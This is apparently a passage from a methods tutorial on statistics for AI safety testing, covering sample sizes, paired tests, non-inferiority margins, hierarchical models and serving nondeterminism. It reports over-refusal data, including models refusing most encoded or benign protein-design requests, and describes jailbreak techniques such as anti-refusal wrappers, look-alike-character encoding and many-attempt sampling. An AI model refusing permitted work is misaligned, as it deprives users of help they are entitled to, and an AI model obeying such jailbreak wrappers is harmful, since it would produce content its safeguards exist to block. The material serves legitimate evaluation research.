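An evaluator can work out the required number of prompts before testing. Let $\delta$ be the difference to detect, $n$ the number of prompts for each model, and $v = p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)$. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{v/n}$. A result is significant at the two-sided 5% level if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. In 80% of studies, the observed difference will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. To have 80% power, the true difference must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, which gives

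$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2}.$$

To tell 2% from 4%, $v$ is 0.0196 + 0.0384 = 0.058 and $\delta^2$ is 0.0004, so each model needs about 1,140 prompts.

| True violation rates | Prompts for each model | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 39 and 20 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 | 46 and 23 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,050 | 47 and 24 |

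To detect a halving of a low violation rate, an evaluator needs enough prompts to expect roughly 47 violations from the worse system. That figure hardly changes from one low rate to another. If some prompts are paraphrases of others, the number of prompts must also be multiplied by the design effect.

Kaur's figure of 3,679 prompts for telling 0.5% from 1%, quoted in the first section, is lower than the 4,670 in the table. It matches a one-sided test, which detects a difference in only one direction and uses 1.645 instead of 1.96. A one-sided test suits an evaluator who would act the same way whether a defence had no effect or made matters worse.

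Small studies also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 500 prompts for each model and true rates of 4% and 2%, power is 46%. The observed difference must reach about 2.1 points to be significant, so nearly every significant result overstates the true difference of 2 points.

### Testing both systems on the same prompts

A comparison needs fewer prompts if both systems answer the same ones. Some prompts are harder to defend against than others, and when both systems face the same hard prompts, that variation largely cancels out of the difference. Miller recommends subtracting the two scores on each prompt and computing the standard error from those differences:

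$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s_A-s_B)/n}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A,s_B)}.$$

The higher the correlation between the systems' scores, the smaller the standard error.

With one yes-or-no result per prompt, only the prompts on which the systems disagree carry information about which is safer. *McNemar's exact test* uses just those prompts. If the systems are equally safe, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Suppose model A fails on 20 of 500 prompts and model B on 10. The result depends on how many of those failures they share:

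| | 8 shared failures | No shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Only A fails | 12 prompts | 20 prompts |
| Only B fails | 2 prompts | 10 prompts |
| McNemar's exact p-value | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| Paired 95% interval for the difference | 0.5 to 3.5 points | −0.1 to 4.1 points |

A 12–2 split is rare for a fair coin, but a 20–10 split is not rare enough to be statistically significant. Fisher's test ignores the pairing and gives about 0.09 in both cases. Readers can't run the paired test from the two totals, 20 and 10, alone. They also need the number of shared failures or, better, the result for every prompt.

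Pairing also reduces the sample size needed. If $d$ is the share of prompts on which the systems disagree, $d-\delta^2$ replaces $v$ in the formula. At the disagreement rate in the table's first column, 14 in 500, distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 540 prompts instead of 1,140.

McNemar's test cannot reach the two-sided 5% level when two models' results differ on five or fewer prompts, because even a 5–0 split gives a p-value of 0.06. This limit applied when Zhang and colleagues compared two training stages of one model on 100 harmful prompts. The refusal rate fell from 99% to 94%, and all five changed results went from refusal to non-refusal.

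When the evaluator collects several responses per prompt, Miller's more general formula applies:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\bigl(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\bigr)}{\delta^2}.$$

The two $z$ values are the 1.96 and 0.84 used above. $\omega^2$ is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the two systems' long-run rates. As before, $\sigma^2$ is the variance among responses to the same prompt and $K$ is the number of responses, but each system now has its own $\sigma^2$ and $K$. All three variances must be estimated from earlier data. In Miller's example, where $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and the responses add no variance, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. Miller therefore suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions.

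That advice is optimistic for a hosted model with sampled responses. If $\sigma^2$ is 1/6 for each model, as in another of Miller's examples, one response per question raises the requirement from 969 to about 3,880 questions. Ten responses per question reduce it to about 1,260.

### No difference, and no worse by more than a margin

Developers often want to show that a change has not made a model less safe. A non-significant difference is poor evidence for that, because a small enough study will almost never find a significant one. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested one defence on 20 prompts, and 12 attacks succeeded with the defence and 10 without it. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.75. If the counts are treated as independent samples, they are compatible with anything from a 19-point decrease in the attack success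 rate to a 37-point increase. Niloy and Rahaman call the difference too small to support a strong claim.

A *non-inferiority test* checks whether the new system is worse than the old one by less than a margin fixed in advance. The evaluator computes an interval for the increase in the violation rate and declares the new system non-inferior if the upper end is below the margin. A one-sided 5% test uses a 90% interval because only the upper end matters. A study that is too small has a wide interval and usually fails the test, so the developer has a reason to collect enough data. If both systems have a true violation rate of 2%, showing non-inferiority with a margin of 1 percentage point and 80% power requires about 2,420 unpaired prompts per system.

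*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) used such a test for a change in serving software. It studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. Running fewer experts is faster but made some models comply with more harmful requests. Its method runs the full number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the response, and fewer after that.

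For the final check, they collected 889 harmful requests that had played no part in the design, and wrapped each in a text telling the model not to refuse. Before generating any responses, they set the rule that SafeStart would count as non-inferior to the original model if the upper end of a 90% Tango interval was below 3 percentage points. (The Tango interval is a counterpart of the Wilson interval for paired data.) An automatic grader then produced these changes in the violation rate:

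| Model | Fewer experts throughout | With SafeStart | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +21.4 points | +0.6 points | Yes |
| OLMoE | +10.3 points | +0.8 points | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +5.8 points | +2.6 points | No |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite fails because the interval extends beyond the 3-point margin, even though the estimated increase is only 2.6 points. The data can't rule out that SafeStart is worse by more than the margin, but they don't show that it is.

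A system can also be measurably worse and still non-inferior. On an earlier set of 472 prompts, as scored by a second grader, violations rose by an average of 1.5 points across the three models, with a 90% interval from 0.2 to 2.8. The interval lies above zero and below the 3-point margin, so it supports the conclusion that violations rose, but by less than the margin.

The conclusion depends on the margin. The three original models already failed on 24% to 47% of these requests with the earlier prompts, so 3 points is a modest increase. For a system with a 1% violation rate, the same margin would allow nearly four times as many violations. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues disclose that they chose the 3-point margin after two models in the main study had run but before generating any of the 889 final responses. They also print a digital fingerprint of the analysis script, but it appears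 in the same paper as the results, so readers still have to trust the stated date.

Many individual results can also change while the overall rate stays the same, and only paired data can show this. When Qwen1.5-MoE ran with fewer experts on plain requests without the added text, its violation rate did not change, but 28 of the 472 verdicts did, 14 in each direction. Rerunning the original model changed 9 verdicts.

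### Testing harmless requests as well

A system that refuses every request has a violation rate of zero, so a comparison of violation rates alone will favour it. Zhang and colleagues sent four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They sent each request in plain text and again in an encoded version, with letters replaced by look-alike characters and a note that the text was encoded. The table shows how often each model refused.

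| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama and Qwen look almost equally safe on encoded harmful requests, with Llama slightly ahead. But Llama also refuses nearly all encoded harmless requests, while Qwen still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless requests have to be encoded in the same way to reveal this difference, because Llama refuses only 10% of them in plain text but 99% when they are encoded.

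Zhang and colleagues summarise each model by its *harm gap*, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. With encoded requests, the gap is 0 points for Llama and 61 for Qwen. In the comparison of training stages mentioned above, the gap rose from 20 to 46 points while refusals of harmful requests fell slightly. An evaluator who tested only harmful requests would have seen no improvement, and perhaps a small decline.

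The gap alone doesn't show how often a model refuses harmful or harmless requests. A model that refuses 61% of harmful requests and no harmless ones has the same 61-point gap as Qwen, but it complies with more than four times as many harmful requests. Some developers may also accept refusing all text in odd characters, since few legitimate users send it. Zhang and colleagues take no position on that.

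Conversely, a comparison that measures only refusals of safe prompts can miss an increase in violations. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran Qwen1.5-MoE with fewer experts, its refusals of safe prompts fell from 24.0% to 18.8%, but the same change raised its violation rate under the jailbreak by 18.4 points on their main test set.

Researchers often don't test defences on harmless prompts, or use very few. Niloy and Rahaman reduced successful attacks most by instructing the model to refuse harmful requests however they are framed, but they didn't measure how often this instruction made it refuse harmless ones. They tested their other three defences on ten harmless prompts each. Even if a filter blocks none of the ten, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false-refusal rate is 26%.

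### When a study makes many comparisons

At the 5% level, about one comparison in twenty will be significant when no real difference exists. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran seven original models four times each, with the prompts in a different order, and compared each new run with the first on three versions of the test. The models had not changed, but 4 of the 84 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, close to the 4.2 that chance alone would produce on average.

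Niloy and Rahaman compared seven models on 250 prompts each. Of the 21 pairs of models, 14 had p-values below 0.05. Niloy and Rahaman did not correct for the number of tests because they considered the study exploratory. If all seven models had been equally safe, about one pair would have been significant by chance, so false positives can't explain most of the 14. A few could still be false positives, and the uncorrected p-values don't show which.

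The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 21 tests, a p-value would have to be below 0.0024. Holm's method gives the same protection but rejects at least as many null hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Recalculating the tests from the published violation rates again gives 14 significant pairs, nine of which remain significant under Holm's method. Six of those nine involve the one model that failed far more often than the rest.

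The corrected count could be higher with a paired test. All seven models answered the same prompts, but Niloy and Rahaman used the Mann-Whitney test, which treats the samples as independent and, for yes-or-no results, amounts to comparing two unpaired rates. McNemar's test, which pairs the results by prompt, might have detected some of the smaller differences if the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

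Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also had 21 main tests, one for each combination of seven models and three prompt versions. They corrected these with Holm's method and described nearly all their other tests as exploratory. As with the margin, they chose this set after running two of the models. They therefore repeated the correction on the 15 tests from the five later models, and OLMoE's increase under the jailbreak was still significant.

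Correcting for the number of tests doesn't account for analysis choices that aren't reflected in that number. Niloy and Rahaman used a grader that sorted responses into four categories. After seeing its results, they decided to count both "harmful" and "partial" responses as violations. This rule gives an overall violation rate of 29.1%, while counting only "harmful" responses gives 2.6%. They disclose the choice and call their main findings provisional, but a reader can't tell how many of the 21 comparisons would have come out differently under a rule set beforehand.

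### When two rates measure different things

All these methods assume that the two rates measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published attack success rates often don't, in which case no interval or test can make the comparison meaningful. They start by distinguishing a higher success rate from a better attack. If one attack has a success rate of 65% and another 40%, calling the first *better* makes a claim about cases beyond the test and assumes that success rates are a good measure of what makes an attack better.

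Each observed rate estimates a probability in the population that the threat model describes. That probability also depends on how the results of several attempts combine into one result per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison:

- *Conceptual coherence*: comparing the two underlying probabilities would support the claim, if they were known exactly.
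- *Measurement validity*: each observed rate is an accurate measurement of its probability.

They compare a failure of coherence to a medical study that measures two-year survival under a new treatment but three-year survival under an old one. A larger sample would make both survival estimates more precise, but they would still cover different periods.

Their first example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of prompts, compared with 31% for an established attack called GCG. For each prompt, they collected eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 in total, and counted a success if the highest-scoring one was harmful. GCG spent 500 steps optimising a string of characters to add to the prompt, then got one response. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the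 time.

To test whether the sampling settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 49 responses per setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% in almost every setting. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature, because higher temperatures gave more prompts a small chance of success instead of almost none. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from making many attempts with random sampling.

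In the second example, Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, giving each about 50 attempts per prompt but giving the baseline, the unmodified prompt, only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts as well, at a temperature of 2.0, it succeeded on 83% of prompts against Llama 2 7B. The best of the 17 attacks had a reported rate of 88%, and most were below 60%. This comparison isn't exact either, since the two studies used different graders, and some of the 83% may be false alarms, which accumulate over repeated attempts. Even so, if an attack doesn't clearly beat repeating the unmodified prompt the same number of times, we can't conclude that its method adds anything.

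Measurement validity fails when the grader's errors differ between systems, as in the previous section. This can happen even when the grader is equally accurate on both. In an example from the paper, two systems each have a true violation rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the grader catches 90% of violations and flags 30% of harmless responses, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of violations and flags 16% of harmless responses, so the measured rate is 46%.

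The best reply starts from Kaur, who accepts the criticism but denies that it makes safety tests nearly worthless. Kaur argues that each test still supports particular claims, and that the evaluator's task is to state which. The two conditions are sufficient for a meaningful comparison but may not be necessary. A mismatched comparison can still be informative when we know which system the mismatch favours. Suppose system A fails on 5% of prompts within 100 attempts, and system B fails on 20% of the same prompts at the first attempt, with the same attack and an equally accurate grader. A's failure rate at one attempt can't be higher than its rate at 100, so A is safer on those prompts.

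This reply doesn't justify the comparison in either study. In both, the attack with more attempts also had the higher success rate, so the extra attempts alone could have produced the result. Huang and colleagues could instead argue that attackers care about total cost, and that 392 quick responses may cost less than 500 optimisation steps. Comparing attacks at equal cost is coherent, but the study would then have to report the cost of each attack and give plain repetition the same budget.

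## Variation in a defence's effect across models

A defence that works on one model can fail on another. The defence from the previous section, tested by Niloy and Rahaman, has the model paraphrase each prompt before answering it. On Mistral-7B, 12 of 20 attacks succeeded with the defence, compared with 10 without it. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut successful attacks from 9 in 20 to 1. The two effects differ by 50 percentage points, with a standard error of about 20, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The grader is a more plausible one, because it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. In the main study, at least 49 of the 102 apparent successes against Llama-3.1-8B were such refusals.

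### Models as the sample

Suppose researchers test a defence on five models, with so many prompts that the error within each model is negligible. The violation rate changes by −12, −10, −8, −2 and +1 percentage points. The researchers need no further statistics to say that the defence helped on these five models, because the average change is −6.2 points and four of the five models improved.

The claim "this defence helps on models" is about a population of models, and these five are a sample from it. The standard deviation $s$ of the five changes is 5.5 points. With $M$ models and an average change of $\bar d$, the 95% interval for the population's average is

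$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{M}} = -6.2 \pm 2.776\times\frac{5.5}{\sqrt5},$$

or −13.0 to +0.6 points. The multiplier $t$ is 2.776 instead of the usual 1.96 because five models give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval includes zero, so the data don't establish that the defence helps on average.

A developer who wants to add the defence to a sixth model needs a *prediction interval*, which should contain the effect on one new model. It has to allow for the spread between models as well as for the uncertainty in the average:

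$$\bar d \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1M} = -6.2 \pm 16.7,$$

or −22.9 to +10.5 points. If effects follow a normal distribution, the defence has about an 18% chance of making the new model worse.

More prompts can't narrow either interval much. If each of the five effects had a standard error of 1.5 points, the standard error of the population average would be about 2.55 points. A hundred times as many prompts would lower it only to 2.46, whereas testing ten models instead of five would lower it to 1.80. With 20 models and the same mean and spread, the interval for the average would run from −8.8 to −3.6, so the researchers could conclude that the defence helps on average. The prediction interval would still run from −18.0 to +5.6, because testing more models doesn't reduce the differences between them.

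### Separating the sources of variation

Real tests have error within each model too, and the same prompts usually go to every model. A *hierarchical model* is a statistical model that estimates all these sources of variation together. Let $p$ be the probability that AI model $i$ produces a violation on prompt $j$, and let $d$ be 1 with the defence and 0 without it. A simple version is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + m_i + q_j + c_{ij} + d\,(\delta + u_i).$$

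The left side is the log-odds of a violation, which can take any value, so the predicted probability stays between 0 and 1. On the right, $\mu$ sets the general level, $m_i$ shifts it for a model and $q_j$ shifts it for a prompt. The term $c_{ij}$ shifts it for one combination of model and prompt, for instance when a generally safe model fails on a request in a language it handles badly. The defence's average effect is $\delta$, and $u_i$ is how far its effect on model $i$ departs from that average. The analysis treats the $m_i$, $q_j$, $c_{ij}$ and $u_i$ as draws from separate normal distributions around zero and estimates the standard deviation of each. The standard deviation of the $u_i$ describes how well the defence carries over to new models. To separate $c_{ij}$ from random variation in the responses, the evaluator needs several responses to each combination.

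Measuring a defence's effect in log-odds also removes some of the variation between models that percentage points create. Suppose a defence halves the odds of a violation in two models. The violation rate falls by 15 points in a model that starts at 40% and by 1 point in a model that starts at 2%, but the change in log-odds is the same.

The hierarchical model also adjusts the estimate for each individual model through *partial pooling*, which moves noisy estimates further towards the average than precise ones. Suppose the five effects above each have a standard error of 4 points, roughly what 200 prompts per condition give at violation rates near 20%. Their observed variance is 30.2, of which sampling error accounts for $4^2 = 16$. The remaining 14.2, or 47% of the total, reflects real differences between models, so partial pooling keeps 47% of each effect's distance from the average. The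 +1 becomes −2.8 and the −12 becomes −8.9. With a standard error of 1.5 points, it would keep 93% of the distance, and the +1 would become +0.5.

This reduces the average error across models, but it depends on a good estimate of the standard deviation between them. With five models, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 3.3 to 15.8 points, even without sampling error.

### The worked cases from AISI and NIST

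*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software that AISI researchers developed for such analyses. The software is Bayesian, so each standard deviation needs a prior. In the first worked example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored an estimated 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two scores and has a much wider interval, because two domains provide little evidence about domains in general.

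The second case compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. GPT-4o did better on one coding benchmark (47–53% against 34–40%) and one reasoning benchmark (80–83% against 75–78%). Ordinary t-tests found the same two differences, so with thousands of questions the hierarchical model did not change the conclusion.

Luettgau and colleagues expect the largest benefit when data are scarce. Their third case uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task at each setting. On most tasks, the attempts all succeeded or all failed. An ordinary binomial model fits this pattern badly, so the team used a beta-binomial model with tasks as the groups. The analysis also lets the effect of reasoning effort differ by AI model and by task difficulty. Replacing reasoning effort with a defence would give nearly the statistical model described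 above. However, only two of the four AI models ran at several levels of effort, and two are too few to estimate how much such an effect varies across models in general.

Anyone reusing these priors on a small study should check them first. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative, but the one in the first case puts 95% probability on a standard deviation between domains below 0.2 in log-odds, or about 5 percentage points near a score of 50%. The two domains differed by 1.8 in log-odds. Thousands of answers were enough to outweigh the prior, but with ten answers per domain it would have made the two estimated scores almost equal. In a small study, a similar prior on the $u_i$ would make a defence look equally effective on every model.

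Their equivalence rule is also unreliable, because it treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model with 100 violations in 1,000 trials has a Wilson interval from 8% to 12%, and one with a single violation in ten trials has an interval from 2% to 40%. The first interval lies inside the second only because the second test had so few trials. A margin fixed in advance, as in a non-inferiority test, avoids this mistake.

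*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. That is an advantage if the estimates are also accurate, but a strong prior can make even an inaccurate estimate stable.

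Keller and colleagues treat benchmark questions as a sample from a larger population. They fitted hierarchical models to the results of 22 hosted models on three benchmarks, which gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods but required more assumptions. NIST shows how the sources of variance differ using two sets of tasks on which the models averaged about 83%. One set has questions about small tables, and the other has questions about whether arguments are logically valid. Results varied more from question to question in the table set, and more between repeated answers to the same question in the logic set. Adding questions would therefore help most with the table set, while collecting repeated answers would help more with the logic set. The analysis supports claims about how the tested models would perform on new questions, but a claim about a 23rd model would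 require the models to be a sample as well.

### Related models count for less

The intervals for the population and for a new model assume that models are *exchangeable*. This means that, before seeing results, the evaluator has no reason to expect a larger effect on one model than on another, and that any new model comes from the same population. Developers often build several models from the same base or training data, which makes their results more alike than those of unrelated models.

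The correction is the same as for paraphrases of one prompt. If the effects on two models from one family have correlation $\rho$, and family $f$ contributes $m_f$ of the $M$ models, the effective number of models is

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M^2}{M+\rho\sum_f m_f(m_f-1)}.$$

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success rates* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models, four derived from Mistral-7B, two from Llama 2 and one from Llama 3. The formula gives $49/(7+14\rho)$, so a within-family correlation of 0.5 would make the seven models equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and a correlation of 1 would make them equivalent to 2.3. (Averaging within each family first would raise the 2.3 to 3.) If the two generations of Llama count as one family, a correlation of 0.5 leaves 3.1. Nobody has measured these correlations for that study,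 and they could differ between defences.

In the five-model example, suppose the three models with the largest improvements (−12, −10 and −8) belong to one family. Most of the apparent evidence then comes from testing that family three times. The family averages are −10, −2 and +1, with a mean of −3.7 instead of −6.2. Treating each family as one observation gives an interval from −17.8 to +10.5 for the average effect, and a prediction interval from −31.9 to +24.6 for a new family.

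Choosing models for convenience limits which models the results apply to. Machado and colleagues used only models with at most 8 billion parameters, because these fit on a single graphics processor and are the most accessible to the public. That is a sensible choice for studying small open models, but adding a hundred more of them would not show how a defence works on a large hosted model.

### Refusals at 19 endpoints

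Hosted models from the same provider can also be related, because the provider can put the same filters in front of all of them. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this might matter. Its 141 prompts about protein design form 47 matched triples. Each triple keeps the task the same but changes the target from a harmless human protein ("benign") to one from a dangerous pathogen ("borderline") and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism ("dual-use"). In May 2026, the researchers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models, with the same short system prompt, and a panel of language models graded the responses.

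Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. (Another passage gives 0.6% to 94.9%, perhaps because the paper defines refusal inconsistently.) The variance in log-odds was 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts. A model one standard deviation above the average therefore has about five times the average odds of refusing, while a prompt one standard deviation above the average has 2.5 times the average odds of being refused.

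After adjusting for task and risk level, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high on Anthropic's models as on the others. The interval depends on what counts as the sample:

| Unit treated as independent | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 14.6 to 30.3 |
| Model | 5.7 to 77.6 |

They consider the wider interval the right one, because a model's provider is the same for every prompt. Even that interval may be too narrow, since it treats Anthropic's four models as independent. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, gave different results in only 6 of 703 matched trials. If the provider is the unit of analysis, Anthropic is a single observation, which can't show how much similar providers vary. The data do show that these four endpoints refused more often than most others in that month. But the paper overstates the effect when it puts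 it well beyond any other provider's, because Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any of the four.

The study also compared ten American models with six Asian ones and found no clear difference (p = 0.39). Although the benchmark produced more than 13,000 graded responses, the sample for this comparison was only 16 models. Weidener and colleagues rightly report the result as a failure to detect an effect, not as evidence that none exists.

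### Instructions, filters and refusals

In a follow-up with 36 of the prompts, Weidener and colleagues tried four other framings on five models: no system prompt, a researcher persona, a statement that the user is a legitimate researcher, and an instruction to refuse when in doubt. The last is a simple defence. Niloy and Rahaman tested a similar reminder, which cut successful attacks by 40 points on both models in their study. The effect of the instruction on refusals varied far more across the five models.

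| Model | Original system prompt | Told to refuse when in doubt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 86.7% | +86.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 35.6% | +35.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 31.1% | +31.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 100.0% | +2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 0.0 |

The average increase in refusal rate is 31 points, but the prediction interval for a new model runs from −74 to +136 points, and no rate can rise by more than 100. The normal distribution fits poorly, partly because Opus 4.7 had almost no room to refuse more. Using log-odds would rule out impossible values, but the estimate would still rest on only five models, two of them from one provider. Weidener and colleagues also picked these five to span the range of refusal rates, so they are not a random sample.

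Under every framing, both Claude models refused all borderline and dual-use prompts, and the endpoint marked most of these refusals as filtered content instead of returning written replies. These results suggest that a filter refuses some requests before they reach the model. The marker is the strongest evidence because it comes from the endpoint. The models' stability across framings also supports this explanation but is not conclusive, since a model trained to refuse such prompts could be just as stable.

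Weidener and colleagues also point out that 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals in the main study carry the same reason code, "safety policy". Their procedure assigns that code automatically to filtered responses, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. When the system prompt described the user as a legitimate researcher, Sonnet 4.6 refused 62% of benign prompts instead of 42%. A filter that reads only the user's prompt would not react to the system prompt, so either the filter reads both or the model makes some of these decisions. The change could also be chance, since it rests on only 12 benign prompts, each sent five times. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the study measures whole access paths and can't attribute the refusals to the model's weights.

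A result on one endpoint may not hold on others, because the same weights behind a different filter could give a different refusal rate. A new defence may also appear useless on an endpoint where an existing filter already blocks everything the defence would catch.

### Claims about one named model

Many decisions concern only particular models. A hospital that has chosen one endpoint can find out whether the defence works there by testing it on enough prompts. A regulator concerned with six particular products can test all six. Niloy and Rahaman recommend testing each defence on the model that will use it. A researcher who recommends a defence to every developer is making a wider claim, and needs a varied sample of models and a prediction interval.

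Partial pooling can mislead a reader interested in only one product. In the example with a standard error of 4 points, the model with a measured change of +1 has an interval of −6.8 to +8.8 on its own data, while its pooled estimate is −2.8. The pooled figure is probably closer to the truth if the product resembles the other four models, but if it has an unusual filter, pooling makes a useless defence look helpful. An evaluator can publish both figures, but should put the product's own result first when there is reason to think it differs from the rest.

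A claim about a named model should also state the version, because results from earlier releases may not hold for the next one. Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the benign prompts in *RefusalBench*, whereas Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about a third.

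## Different answers to identical requests

A fixed version of a model can give different answers to the same request. Part of this variation is deliberate. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero removes this random choice, because the software then always picks the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*. In practice, answers still vary at temperature zero because of hardware, batching and software. This remaining variation is called *serving nondeterminism*.

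### How other users' requests change an answer

Horace He explains the main cause in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from September 2025. It works as follows:

1. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The batch size affects how the processor divides its work. With a large batch, each core (one of the processor's parallel units) can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software splits a long sum among several cores and then combines their partial sums.
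3. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total.
4. These totals determine the scores of the possible next tokens. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can put the other one first.
5. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer can then diverge.

For a simplified example of the third and fourth steps, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100 and four copies of 0.4. If one core adds them in order, it gets 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 every time. If a second core adds the four small numbers separately, it gets 1.6, and the total of 101.6 rounds to 102. A competing token with a score of 101 would be chosen in the first case but not in the second. Real hardware usually keeps more digits, so the order matters only when two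 tokens' scores are very close.

The other explanation many engineers give, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models, as He shows. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will also return the same answers, but a user controls only one of those requests.

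Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Longer answers have more chances to diverge. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, 63% of 1,000-token answers would change somewhere, but only 5% of 50-token refusals would.

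### Serving software that gives repeatable answers

A *kernel* is a small program that performs one operation on the processor. Thinking Machines Lab wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Three operations needed new kernels: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that combines information from earlier tokens). Attention was the hardest, because the server may also process a long prompt in several parts. For attention, the lab fixed the size of each piece of the sum instead of the number of pieces. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens, for example, always consists of three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

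With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some optimisation.

The developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, reduced the slowdown further. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with two of the three attention libraries tested, and of 45% to 55% with the third. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in ordinary mode and only one in deterministic mode. At that time, deterministic mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models or models split across more than two processors. The first limit was specific to SGLang, since Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts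 model.

An evaluator who runs an open model can turn on a deterministic mode, but on a hosted endpoint only the provider can. Even batch-invariant kernels may give different results on another type of processor or with another software version, so an evaluator has to keep those fixed too. Determinism also doesn't make a result more representative, because repeating one answer doesn't show how often the model would have given a different one.

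### How far scores move between runs

Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have made the outputs deterministic. No model consistently gave the same outputs or the same accuracy. The largest variation in accuracy between runs, across the 40 combinations of model and task, was 15%, so most combinations varied less.

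They also report a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. This presumably compares scores based on the best and the worst of the ten answers to each question. If so, for up to 70% of the questions on at least one task, the model answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, which is much more variation than the overall accuracy would suggest.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) reported in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, an earlier version of the study, that industry insiders had suggested the variation comes from mixing different users' data. This mixing may be essential to using the hardware efficiently, in which case providers are unlikely to stop doing it.

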